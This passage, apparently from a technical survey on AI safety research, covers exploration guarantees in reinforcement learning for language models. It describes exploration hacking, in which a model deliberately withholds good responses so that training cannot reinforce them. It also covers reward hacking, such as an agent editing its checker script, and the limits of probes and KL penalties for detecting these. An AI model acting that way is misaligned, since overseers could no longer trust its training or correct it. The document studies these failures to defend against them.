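where $\theta_t$ stands for the network's weights at step $t$. UCB1 returns to a neglected option because its index has risen, and anyone can check that the program computes the index correctly. A developer can check just as easily that a training run samples from the network, but this shows only that the run will try whatever the network produces. To show that it will try the good responses, the developer has to know that the network gives them enough probability, and the network's behaviour is exactly what is in doubt.

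Most methods for deliberate exploration still depend on what the model samples. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write sets of responses that are accurate as a group and varied in their reasoning. This improves pass@k, but the model still writes every response in the set. A novelty bonus likewise rewards an unusual response only after the model has given it. Even SpannerSampling, which selects the responses to rate, draws them from the base model.

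With text, it may be hard to explore without relying on the model being trained. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* says it is unclear which exploration techniques from earlier deep reinforcement learning, if any, can scale to modern language models. It suggests that a pretrained model's knowledge may be the key to exploring efficiently. If so, the most practical methods will rely heavily on the network whose exploration the developer wants to verify.

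### Exploration hacking and ordinary failure

Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* describes exploration hacking as a model intentionally giving very low probability to actions that would perform well, so that training doesn't sample and reinforce them. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* treats it as a form of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Evaluators also sometimes use reinforcement learning to test what a model can do, and *When can we trust model evaluations?* names the absence of exploration hacking as the key assumption of such tests.

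A model can fail to explore without doing so strategically. *LAD* (2026) cites several studies in which entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model whose responses have become nearly identical misses available reward, and its training record may look just like that of a model deliberately holding back.

Ordinary exploration failures and exploration hacking differ in why the good response is rare. In an ordinary failure, the model never learned the response, or earlier updates suppressed it. Exploration hacking depends on the model recognising that it is in training and that training will reinforce what it does. In the clearest cases, the model also knows which behaviour would earn the reward. The good response may therefore be common, in exploration hacking, wherever the model sees no sign of training.

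The coverage coefficient, which compares the ideal policy's probabilities with the base model's, makes this precise. Let $x$ be a question as it appears in training, and $x'$ the same question in a setting that doesn't resemble training. A model could give the best response $y^{\star}$ these probabilities:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{\star} \mid x) = 10^{-12}, \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{\star} \mid x') = 0.3.$$

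Suppose $y^{\star}$ earns 1 and every other response earns 0. With $\beta = 0.02$, the ideal policy almost always gives $y^{\star}$ in both settings, so the coefficient is about 3.3 for $x'$ and about $10^{12}$ for $x$. Sixteen responses to $x'$ would include $y^{\star}$ at least once 99.7% of the time, while a million responses to $x$ would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The guarantee requires coverage on the prompts used in training, which a test in some other setting can't establish.

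A large difference in performance between settings can expose a problem. Redwood Research suggests changing prompt details that shouldn't matter to the task and checking whether performance changes much. It also suggests looking for unusually poor results compared with similar tasks or with models of other sizes. These comparisons can help only if the model performs well in at least one of the cases compared.

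In 2026, researchers reported that language models they had deliberately trained to under-explore could keep reinforcement learning from bringing out some of their abilities. This shows that the failure is possible, but not that it arises without such training.

### Forcing the model to be random

One obvious repair is to take some of the choice away from the model. Suppose that at each token, with probability $\eta$, the sampler ignores the model and picks uniformly from a vocabulary of $k$ tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least $\eta/k$, and every string of $L$ tokens has a probability of at least $(\eta/k)^L$. Unlike coverage, this minimum doesn't depend on the network at all. With 10% noise, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a string of 20 tokens, it is

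$$\left(\frac{0.1}{50{,}000}\right)^{20} = (2 \times 10^{-6})^{20} \approx 10^{-114}.$$

More noise would not solve the problem, because the minimum would still be only about $10^{-94}$ even if the sampler did not use the model at all. Even 10% noise would corrupt almost all the training data, since only about one 100-token response in 38,000 would contain no random token.

The minimum is too pessimistic if only a few tokens have to come up by chance. Suppose one random token were enough to start the good response, and the model would write the other 19 itself. At 10% noise, this would happen about once in 3.7 million responses, and a large training run could sample that many. If two specific tokens had to come up by chance, it would happen about once in 1.7 trillion. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* makes the same general point that random sampling is more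 likely to find high-reward actions when they are similar to low-reward ones.

UK AISI asks whether an entropy bonus or a KL constraint could prevent exploration hacking without making training much less efficient. An entropy bonus rewards variety of any kind. For example, a policy that spreads its probability evenly over a million worthless responses has an entropy of 13.8 nats, and adding or removing one rare good response would barely change that.

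The usual KL penalty has a less obvious weakness. Suppose a trusted reference model gives $y^{\star}$ 5% of the time, and the trained model behaves identically except that it never gives $y^{\star}$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.05.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is about 0.005 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is small because the divergence averages over the trained model's responses, so a response it never gives doesn't enter the average. The divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, would be infinite. But even that version would help only if the reference model gave $y^{\star}$ often enough, and the usual reference is the same network before training.

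Redwood Research suggests two other ways to make the trials less dependent on one model's choices. The first is to train a varied group of models together and reinforce in all of them the best response any of them finds. One model that gives $y^{\star}$ in 1% of its responses would then be enough. This works only if the models differ in which responses they leave out, and models with similar pretraining may not. The second is to add noise to the network's internal calculations instead of its output, which could change a whole response without filling it with random words. Redwood Research says this didn't help in earlier experiments but thinks it might be made to work.

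### Evidence about the reward still missing

A developer who can't force a model to explore can instead estimate how much reward it is missing. Buhl and colleagues list several ways to do this, most of which are better at detecting missing reward than at ruling it out.

Best-of-$N$ with a trusted model, one the developer has separate reasons to believe isn't holding back, is the easiest to carry out. If the trusted model's best response out of $N$ scores 0.7 on average and the trained model averages 0.5, the trained model is missing at least 0.2 of the achievable reward. In the example of the model that bluffs about its proofs for a reward of 0.4, if a trusted model admits in 1% of its responses that it can't verify the proof, a batch of 300 of those responses would contain an admission about 95% of the time. The admission would earn the full reward of 1, which would show that the bluffing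 model is missing 0.6.

The comparison is much less useful once the trained model is well ahead of every trusted one. The trained model could then match or beat the best of 300 trusted responses and still fall far short of the best it could do. Increasing $N$ soon takes a lot of compute, because a response that the trusted model gives once in a billion attempts takes about three billion draws to find with 95% confidence.

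To avoid repeating this search for every model, UK AISI suggests training a predictor of how much reward further exploration would bring. The predictor would need examples of runs where someone knows what remained to be found. If developers had later fixed some runs that suffered entropy collapse and recorded the improvement, it could learn to spot the usual signs of collapse. But if nobody ever found the better behaviour in a certain kind of run, the predictor would wrongly learn that such runs had nothing left to find. A model that deliberately withholds behaviour may also leave signs that differ from those of the ordinary failures in the data.

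In debate, if Alice's reward holds up while her policy is frozen and Bob trains further, UK AISI would count this as evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. But her reward may hold up only because Bob never tried checking for flaws, and even if Bob explored perfectly, the test could miss a better strategy that Alice avoids. Suppose she always uses an argument that wins 40% of debates against any opponent, and never uses another that would win 70%. More training for Bob would leave her at 40%, so she would pass the test while winning 30 percentage points less often than she could. To detect this, the developer would have to freeze Bob and look for a better Alice. If Alice chose which arguments to try in that search, she could avoid the better one again. A different model could search in her place, but the developer would need evidence about how well that model explores.

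These difficulties help explain why Buhl and colleagues expect to need new methods for examining the network itself. One method they hope for is a formal heuristic explanation, an argument that uses a network's internals to estimate its behaviour without proving it. If a debater has stopped improving, such an explanation might indicate whether training reached an equilibrium or the debater merely stopped exploring. UK AISI is unsure whether attempts to interpret a network's mechanisms will scale to a sufficient understanding of advanced models.

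*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from simpler internal methods. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team's tools included linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the numbers a network computes while processing text (its activations). The probes did better than reading or prompting the models, but they raised false alarms, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them. Without training the models, the team classified only one of the five correctly. Probes that unreliable may help direct an investigation, but a developer couldn't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is missing.

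Singular learning theory, which studies the shape of the loss around a trained network's weights, offers a different kind of internal evidence. Many changes to the weights in this region have almost no effect on the loss. Buhl and colleagues hope to use this structure to predict whether additional training data would raise the reward by an unusually large amount. A large predicted effect would suggest that the model is close to behaviour it isn't showing. The method would be less informative if that behaviour were far from the current weights, or if the candidate data didn't include suitable examples. The work they cite applies these ideas to small language models.

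### Eliciting bad contexts

If a model gives a response readily in one context and almost never in another, a developer could search for the first context. *Eliciting bad contexts*, by UK AISI researchers, defines the problem as starting from a context where a model behaves well and finding a related one where the same model would behave badly. The search would probably require access to the network's internals, but the developer could easily check the result by running the model in the context found.

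In debate, the "bad" context would be one where the model makes a counterargument that it normally avoids and that would change who wins. The search could be expensive, so the researchers suggest running it only occasionally and training cheaper models or classifiers on the results. They think this task may be easier than getting a model to reveal everything it knows, because they assume there is a way to confirm that a context is bad once it is found. They say that none of the approaches they mention work yet.

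A commenter objects that enough optimisation of the input can make a language model output almost anything, so a bad context would exist for every model, including perfectly honest ones. The commenter cites a finding that controlling the numerical vector for a single input position is enough to dictate about 124 output tokens half the time. The researchers agree that this is a problem. They want a definition that excludes jailbreaks (inputs designed to break a model's normal restrictions), but they don't have a full one.

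The objection may matter less when the goal is to find missing reward. If a strange input leads Bob to write a strong counterargument, a judge can score that counterargument in the original debate, however the developer obtained it. A high score shows that Bob's usual policy was missing reward, whether or not he had avoided the counterargument deliberately. But the search must produce the counterargument, and a failed search doesn't show that none exists. The researchers add that constructing a whole bad context might be harder for a model than knowing that one exists.

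### Demonstrations as a substitute for exploration

Other researchers expect the problem to be manageable for many tasks without any such search. *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* proposes that if a model that isn't wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training techniques can, with rare exceptions, get it to do the task. Redwood Research's two posts argue more narrowly that a developer can train the model to imitate good examples from people or other models, so that later exploration starts from behaviour at least that good.

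Supervised training works here because a demonstrator supplies $y^{\star}$, so the model doesn't have to sample it first. Suppose a single weight controls the probability $q$ of giving $y^{\star}$, as one did for how often Bob checked for flaws. Reinforcement learning then follows a gradient of $q(1-q)$, which is about $10^{-12}$ when $q = 10^{-12}$. Supervised training on $y^{\star}$ follows the gradient of $\log q$ instead, which is $1-q$, or almost 1. It also penalises missing responses heavily, because its loss corresponds to the KL divergence in the direction that becomes infinite when $q$ is zero.

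The experiments are encouraging so far. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore the abilities without the password. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations often worked too, but less reliably. Taylor and colleagues also used password-locked models and found that a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both of their underperforming models.

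The two studies had different results on how far the effect spreads. In the 2024 experiments, demonstrations from a restricted domain were often sufficient. In the later experiments, demonstrations of tasks the models already performed normally did not restore their performance on other tasks. A developer may therefore need demonstrations of the specific task on which the model is holding back.

Taylor and colleagues also found that a demonstration sometimes improved the normal models, which made it harder to tell which models had been underperforming deliberately. Even when the investigating team could train the models, it classified only two of the five correctly. This confusion matters less for an exploration guarantee, because missed reward counts the same whether or not the model underperformed deliberately. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to fix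 than models that underperform because of their own goals. Their tasks also had clear correct answers, and both underperforming models came from the same base model.

#### When no demonstrator is good enough

Redwood Research states the limit of the method explicitly. Training on demonstrations brings a model up to the level of the demonstrations or of its own ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. If $V_{\mathrm{demo}}$ is the demonstrator's average reward and imitation loses at most $\varepsilon$, the trained model satisfies

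$$V^{\star} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; (V^{\star} - V_{\mathrm{demo}}) + \varepsilon.$$

The developer can measure $\varepsilon$ by comparing the model with the demonstrator, but this comparison doesn't measure the other term, which is the demonstrator's own distance from the best policy. For example, a model that plays chess like a grandmaster after training on grandmasters' moves might have been able to play much better all along.

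Imitation can also fail even when the demonstrator is good enough, as it did with the human solutions in the POPE experiments. Redwood Research suggests that a model that fails when it imitates human hackers might succeed by breaking the task down in its own way. Long chains of reasoning would also be very expensive to have people write. Redwood Research suggests that people could correct parts of the model's own attempts or rate its success on individual subtasks.

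Debate training is valuable mainly where human demonstrators fall short. People can insert known flaws into arguments and train a debater to point them out. If human critics find 60% of the flaws in a set of research papers and the trained debater also finds 60%, we can't tell whether it could have found 90%. The additional 30% would be flaws that people overlook but could recognise once explained, and a superhuman critic would be most useful for finding these.

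Redwood Research hopes that training a model on examples people can provide will generalise to better behaviour than people can demonstrate. Each correction might make the model hold back less elsewhere, and reinforcing the better behaviour it then tried could lead to further improvement. The evidence for this is weak. When researchers trained a strong password-locked model on a few examples of intermediate quality, it may have done slightly better than the examples, but the effect was inconsistent. Reinforcement learning on such models was reasonably efficient, though not fast enough to suggest a rapid chain of improvements.

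A recent method reduces the need for a strong demonstrator but still depends on sampling. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model comments on a stronger model's answers but doesn't have to know the correct ones. The stronger model, with the comments in its context, then acts as a teacher for the same model without them. A useful comment $f$ on an answer $y$ changes the context, so $\pi(y^{\star} \mid x, y, f)$ may be much higher than $\pi(y^{\star} \mid x)$. But the stronger model still produces both the answers the critic sees and the teacher's guidance. The comments can therefore bring out an answer only if they make the stronger model willing and able to give it.

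An example given with the hypothesis about checkable tasks shows how much depends on the demonstrator. Suppose that only someone who had hacked a certain computer could make a blue banana appear on its screen. Anyone can check for the banana, but a developer who doesn't know how to hack the computer can't demonstrate how to produce it. If the model never tries a successful attack in training, the developer can't tell from the missing banana whether the model is unable to hack the computer or is holding back. Redwood Research therefore expects the difficulty of training a model to stop underperforming to vary by domain. It thinks developers can do this easily in some domains and sees little hope in others.

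## Is more exploration better when the reward is imperfect?

Even when a developer overcomes these obstacles and the model finds the response that earns the most reward, this helps only if that response is also the best one. A search thorough enough to find rare excellent answers will also find rare mistakes in the scoring, which allow reward hacking, meaning that the model scores highly without doing what the designers wanted.

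For example, suppose a base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and a scorer gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. One response in 10,000 is wrong but exploits a fault in the scorer and gets 1.5. Best-of-10 includes such a response about 0.1% of the time and returns a correct answer 89% of the time. Best-of-35 returns a correct answer 99.6% of the time. Best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance of including the exploit, which outscores every correct answer. It therefore returns a correct answer only 37% of the time, even though its average score is 1.32, compared with about 1.00 for best-of-35.

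Training can have the same problem even with a KL penalty. In this example, the optimal policy exploits the fault about 7% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and about 92% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. A learner with an exploration guarantee would come close to the optimal policy in either case without violating the guarantee.

Optimism doesn't solve this, because exploration can correct the learner's beliefs about the score but not errors in the score itself. UCB1 can recover from overrating an untried option because trying it reveals its true value. If the reward comes from a faulty scorer, trying the exploit returns 1.5 every time, and the learner only becomes more confident.

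Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by separately assuming that human judgements in debate reward correct answers reliably enough on the relevant questions.

### How quality falls as the score rises

Developers often score responses with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Reward-model overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the scores but lowers the quality they are supposed to measure.

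Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for large numbers of human ratings. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

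The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gains with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Since the divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a peak at 32 draws would mean that all the gain was gone by about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

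Larger proxies and more training data improved the results. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty finding may depend on their training settings.

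Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods such as DPO, which train the language model directly on preferences. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

A 2026 result relates the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no method can gain more than

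$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The expected maximum of $m$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2\log m}$. If every response is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

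One experiment tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, drawing 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation across the reported settings. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiment used no human preferences. It also trained no policy, as even its version of KL-regularised learning only reweighted existing samples.

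The theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. In the proof that the limit is nearly achievable, the proxy is the correct average reward given the data, so optimizing it harder can't lower expected quality. A decline requires a proxy that is confidently wrong about some responses, like the scorer in the opening example.

### Pessimism about poorly tested responses

Theorists mainly address such errors with pessimism. As in the button example, a pessimistic learner assumes the lowest reward consistent with the data, so it discounts responses whose reward is uncertain. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to training on a fixed set of preferences, where the learner can't ask for new ratings.

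They need a measure of how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the error in the score of response $y$, and let $\varepsilon^2$ be its average square over the base model's responses. For any policy $\pi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|\Delta|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right].$$

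The number $C^{\pi}$ is an average version of the coverage coefficient. It equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$, where the χ²-divergence (chi-squared divergence) $D_{\chi^2}$ is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)^2$ over the base model's responses. Penalizing this divergence therefore discourages reliance on scores that may be wrong.

In the opening example, the scorer is wrong by 1.5 on one response in 10,000, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.015. A policy that always gives a correct answer, in the base model's proportions, has $C^{\pi} = 5$, and its average scoring error is at most 0.034. A policy that always exploits the fault has $C^{\pi} = 10{,}000$, and the limit is 1.5, which equals its actual error. The KL divergences of these policies are 1.6 and 9.2, so the exploiting policy's KL is only about six times as large, while its $C^{\pi}$ is 2,000 times as large.

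Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Under a χ² penalty, the factor is at most on the order of $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the χ²-regularised policy in the example exploits the fault about 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% under KL. It still answers correctly more than 99% of the time.

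Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, χPO, by changing one line of DPO. Wherever DPO uses $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, χPO uses $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and it also clips extreme values. With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, its shortfall against a chosen policy $\pi^{\star}$ is at most on the order of

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^{\star}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

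with probability $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $V_{\max}$ limits the range of rewards that they imply. The bound depends on how well the data cover $\pi^{\star}$, whereas the guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class. Choosing the ideal $\beta$ requires knowing $C^{\pi^{\star}}$, which a developer usually doesn't.

The χPO paper also gives an example where χPO outperforms KL regularization at any penalty strength. A familiar response earns ½, and two rare responses earn 1 and 0. Neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner can't tell which is which. If it guesses wrongly, a weak KL penalty lets it put most of its probability on the worthless response. A stronger penalty prevents this but leaves too much probability on other poor responses. χPO can stay close to the familiar response, with a loss that shrinks like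 $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset size $n$ grows.

In a summarisation test with a one-billion-parameter model, pessimism made little difference under ordinary conditions but a large difference under heavy optimisation. With standard regularisation and one pass through the data, GPT-4o preferred summaries from χPO, the pessimistic method, to a baseline's 56.5% of the time, and DPO's 55.8% of the time. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With four passes and a tenth of the regularisation, χPO won 51.6% of comparisons and DPO won 0.5%.

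Pessimism also has a drawback for exploration. Suppose the one response in 10,000 were an honest admission that deserved its score of 1.5. The χ² penalty would hold it to the same 0.15%, because the calculation uses only its score and its probability under the base model. The guarantee of good results applies only relative to policies that the data cover well, so it offers little help in finding excellent behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

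### How many responses to draw

The same trade-off applies to best-of-$N$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that once $N$ is large enough, its shortfall against a policy $\pi^{\star}$ is at most on the order of

$$R_{\max}\frac{C^{\pi^{\star}}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The fraction shrinks with more draws because a good response is more likely to be among them. The square root grows because more draws also include more responses that the scorer gets wrong. A matching lower bound shows that this growth occurs on some problems.

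With a coverage of 10 and a scoring error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the best $N$ is about 460 and the shortfall is about 0.043, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theoretical minimum shortfall for any method is on the order of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^{\star}}\varepsilon^2}$, or about 0.003. Best-of-$N$ can't always reach this minimum because $N$ controls both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the scorer.

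Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates these two roles. It draws responses from the base model and accepts each with probability proportional to $\max\{0, (\hat{r} - \lambda)/\beta\}$, where $\hat{r}$ is the score and $\lambda$ is a threshold estimated from the samples. This approximates the χ²-regularised policy without any training. With the right $\beta$, it reaches the theoretical minimum up to a constant, and the guarantee holds however large $N$ becomes.

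In experiments with 8,192 draws per question, the results depended on the reward model. On a school mathematics test with the weakest reward model, best-of-$N$ reduced the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-$N$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues had picked the best $\beta$ for each comparison. They suspect that best-of-$N$ does well when answers are marked only right or wrong, as in the opening example, where 35 draws worked almost perfectly.

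Both forms of pessimism require knowing how wrong the scorer is. If a fault affects one response in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and they would have to use a method that doesn't share the fault.

### When extreme errors are not rare enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a more extreme way for a KL penalty to fail. They write the score as true quality plus an error. The failure can occur when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of it exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the base model, while its average quality is no better than the base model's.

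Suppose the base model gets a score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A policy could raise the probability of scores above one million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-5}$ and otherwise behave as before. Those scores average two million, so the change adds about 20 to the average score, but the KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.00015 nats. True quality barely changes, because only one response in 100,000 is different. If the base model's probability of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the probability of scores above one million to $10^{-5}$ would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

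When errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can make the ideal policy's quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove this for cases where quality is also light-tailed, has no upper limit, and is independent of error, though they doubt that this independence holds in practice.

They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using random text, text from a language model and a search for inputs with extreme scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. Using the best input from the search 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

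Capping rewards, for example between 0 and 1, rules out the heavy-tailed failure because false gains can't grow without limit. But a cap doesn't fix ordinary scoring faults. The scorer in the opening example never gives more than 1.5, and the policy still exploited it 92% of the time despite a KL penalty.

### Limiting exploration to what overseers can judge

Some alignment researchers conclude that a learner should explore only where overseers can tell good behaviour from bad. MONA, a training method published in 2025, does this for tasks with many steps. It rewards each step based on an overseer's judgment of the step and its likely consequences, and gives the step no credit for later rewards.

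Suppose a programming agent can edit the script that checks its work and then submit a broken program for full marks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the edit with part of the final reward, so the agent becomes more likely to make it again. If each step is instead rewarded according to an overseer's approval, the edit earns nothing unless the overseer sees a good reason for it. But an unusual step that would have led to an excellent program also earns nothing if the overseer doesn't understand it.

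Supporters can argue that this is worth the lost performance because hacks are hard to remove one at a time. UK AISI worries that developers who keep fixing hackable training tasks will leave behind the hacks that are harder to catch. If a scorer has ten faults and reviewers can recognise nine, fixing those nine leaves only the one they can't recognise, and more exploration makes the model more likely to find it.

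Hacking may also affect behaviour outside the task where the model learned it. UK AISI cites work in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as buggy code, made models misbehave in unrelated areas. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking in its production training was followed by wider misbehaviour. If this is common, letting a model learn a hack so that the hack can be found could do damage that fixing the scorer doesn't undo.

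### Finding the faults while someone can still repair them

The opposing view is that limited exploration hides faults instead of removing them. If training samples only 1,000 responses to a question, an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing. A deployed model that answers the same question a million times will produce it about 100 times. If the system keeps learning during deployment, it may start to reinforce the exploit. Under this view, developers should search as hard as they can during training, when they can still correct the scorer and discard the model.

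The argument holds only if someone notices what the search finds. The scorer gives an exploit a high score, so developers would have to send rare, high-scoring responses to a more careful judge. Huang and colleagues (2024) note that collecting new feedback during training can reduce overoptimisation, though it is often too expensive. With new feedback, optimism makes sense again, because trying an uncertain response produces evidence about its true quality.

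Developers can also search without reinforcing what they find. They could sample 30,000 responses, examine those with the highest scores, fix the scorer and only then train. This avoids teaching the model the exploits the search finds. The search can't reveal exploits that become likely only after training changes the model, so developers would need to repeat it during training.

Debate training includes some of this checking, but debaters also learn to exploit the judge's faults. Suppose a confident tone raises Bob's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, whatever he argues, and he doesn't use it. A test for missing reward would show him forgoing ten percentage points, just as if he had overlooked a good counterargument. Training him until the test found no missing reward would teach him to use the confident tone. Buhl and colleagues' argument therefore needs evidence both that the best-scoring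 strategies are honest and that the debaters have found them.

Researchers could help settle the disagreement by building a scorer with known faults, some obvious and some subtle. They would train one group of models with limited exploration and another with wide exploration and regular repairs to the scorer. The results would favour wide exploration if it left fewer working exploits by the end, including fewer subtle ones, and limited exploration if the repairs mainly replaced obvious exploits with subtle ones, as UK AISI fears. The researchers would also have to test whether models that had learned an exploit still misbehaved elsewhere after the repair.

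Developers also need to know how much good behaviour the limits on exploration prevent. They could measure this on tasks where overseers can't judge the individual steps but can later check the answer, such as predicting the outcome of an experiment. If models trained with limits did nearly as well on these tasks as models trained without them, there would be little reason to accept the risks of wider exploration. But if they did much worse, developers would have a strong incentive to remove the limits, and the safety of the resulting systems would depend on how accurate the scorer remained without them.

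## What an average guarantee says about rare errors and new situations

If the scorer is accurate and a developer has somehow obtained an exploration guarantee, the trained model receives nearly the highest possible reward, on average, in situations like those in training. It may still make errors in a small fraction of cases, and in deployment it will face situations that did not appear in training.

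*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, partly because even a very small failure rate causes many failures when people use a system millions of times. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a single failure can do.

### The low-stakes setting

The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues addresses both problems by assuming a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do little damage. The idea comes from Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). In such a setting, what matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Developers then don't have to anticipate every new situation, because the model can learn from each one afterwards and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

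A low-stakes world can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines one with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand those steps, AI systems could make things steadily worse.

In the formal definition, a system produces outputs $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned model would from then on. Let $\rho$ be the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two outputs. It measures the lasting damage one decision can do, even if the system behaves well afterwards, so a setting with traps has a large $\rho$. The latency $k$ is the number of steps before the developer can retrain the model on what has just happened.

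The goal is a total utility within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned model would achieve. Christiano's argument adds up the losses from single decisions. Let $y^*_t$ be the aligned output at step $t$. Once the system has produced $y_t$, behaving well from the next step on is worth exactly $U_t(y_t)$, so $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\big).$$

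The right-hand side is a regret, which online learning theory can bound in some settings. For convex losses and a fixed target model, stochastic gradient descent keeps this regret at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. Neural network losses aren't convex, and the target here is an aligned model that changes as the trained model improves. Christiano still expects a similar bound, mainly because any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one.

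The definition also assumes that the system sometimes acts at random to explore. Continued training therefore doesn't replace an exploration guarantee.

### What continued training can and can't reduce

Christiano's bound assumes a perfect training objective. Debate doesn't provide one, so Buhl and colleagues give a bound with a second term:

$$O\big(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\big).$$

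Here $\varepsilon'$ is the largest fraction of cases in which the system is wrong at an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.

The term $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is the loss from adapting to new situations. Averaged over $T$ decisions, it is $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as training continues. Retraining sooner makes $k$ smaller, which also lowers this average.

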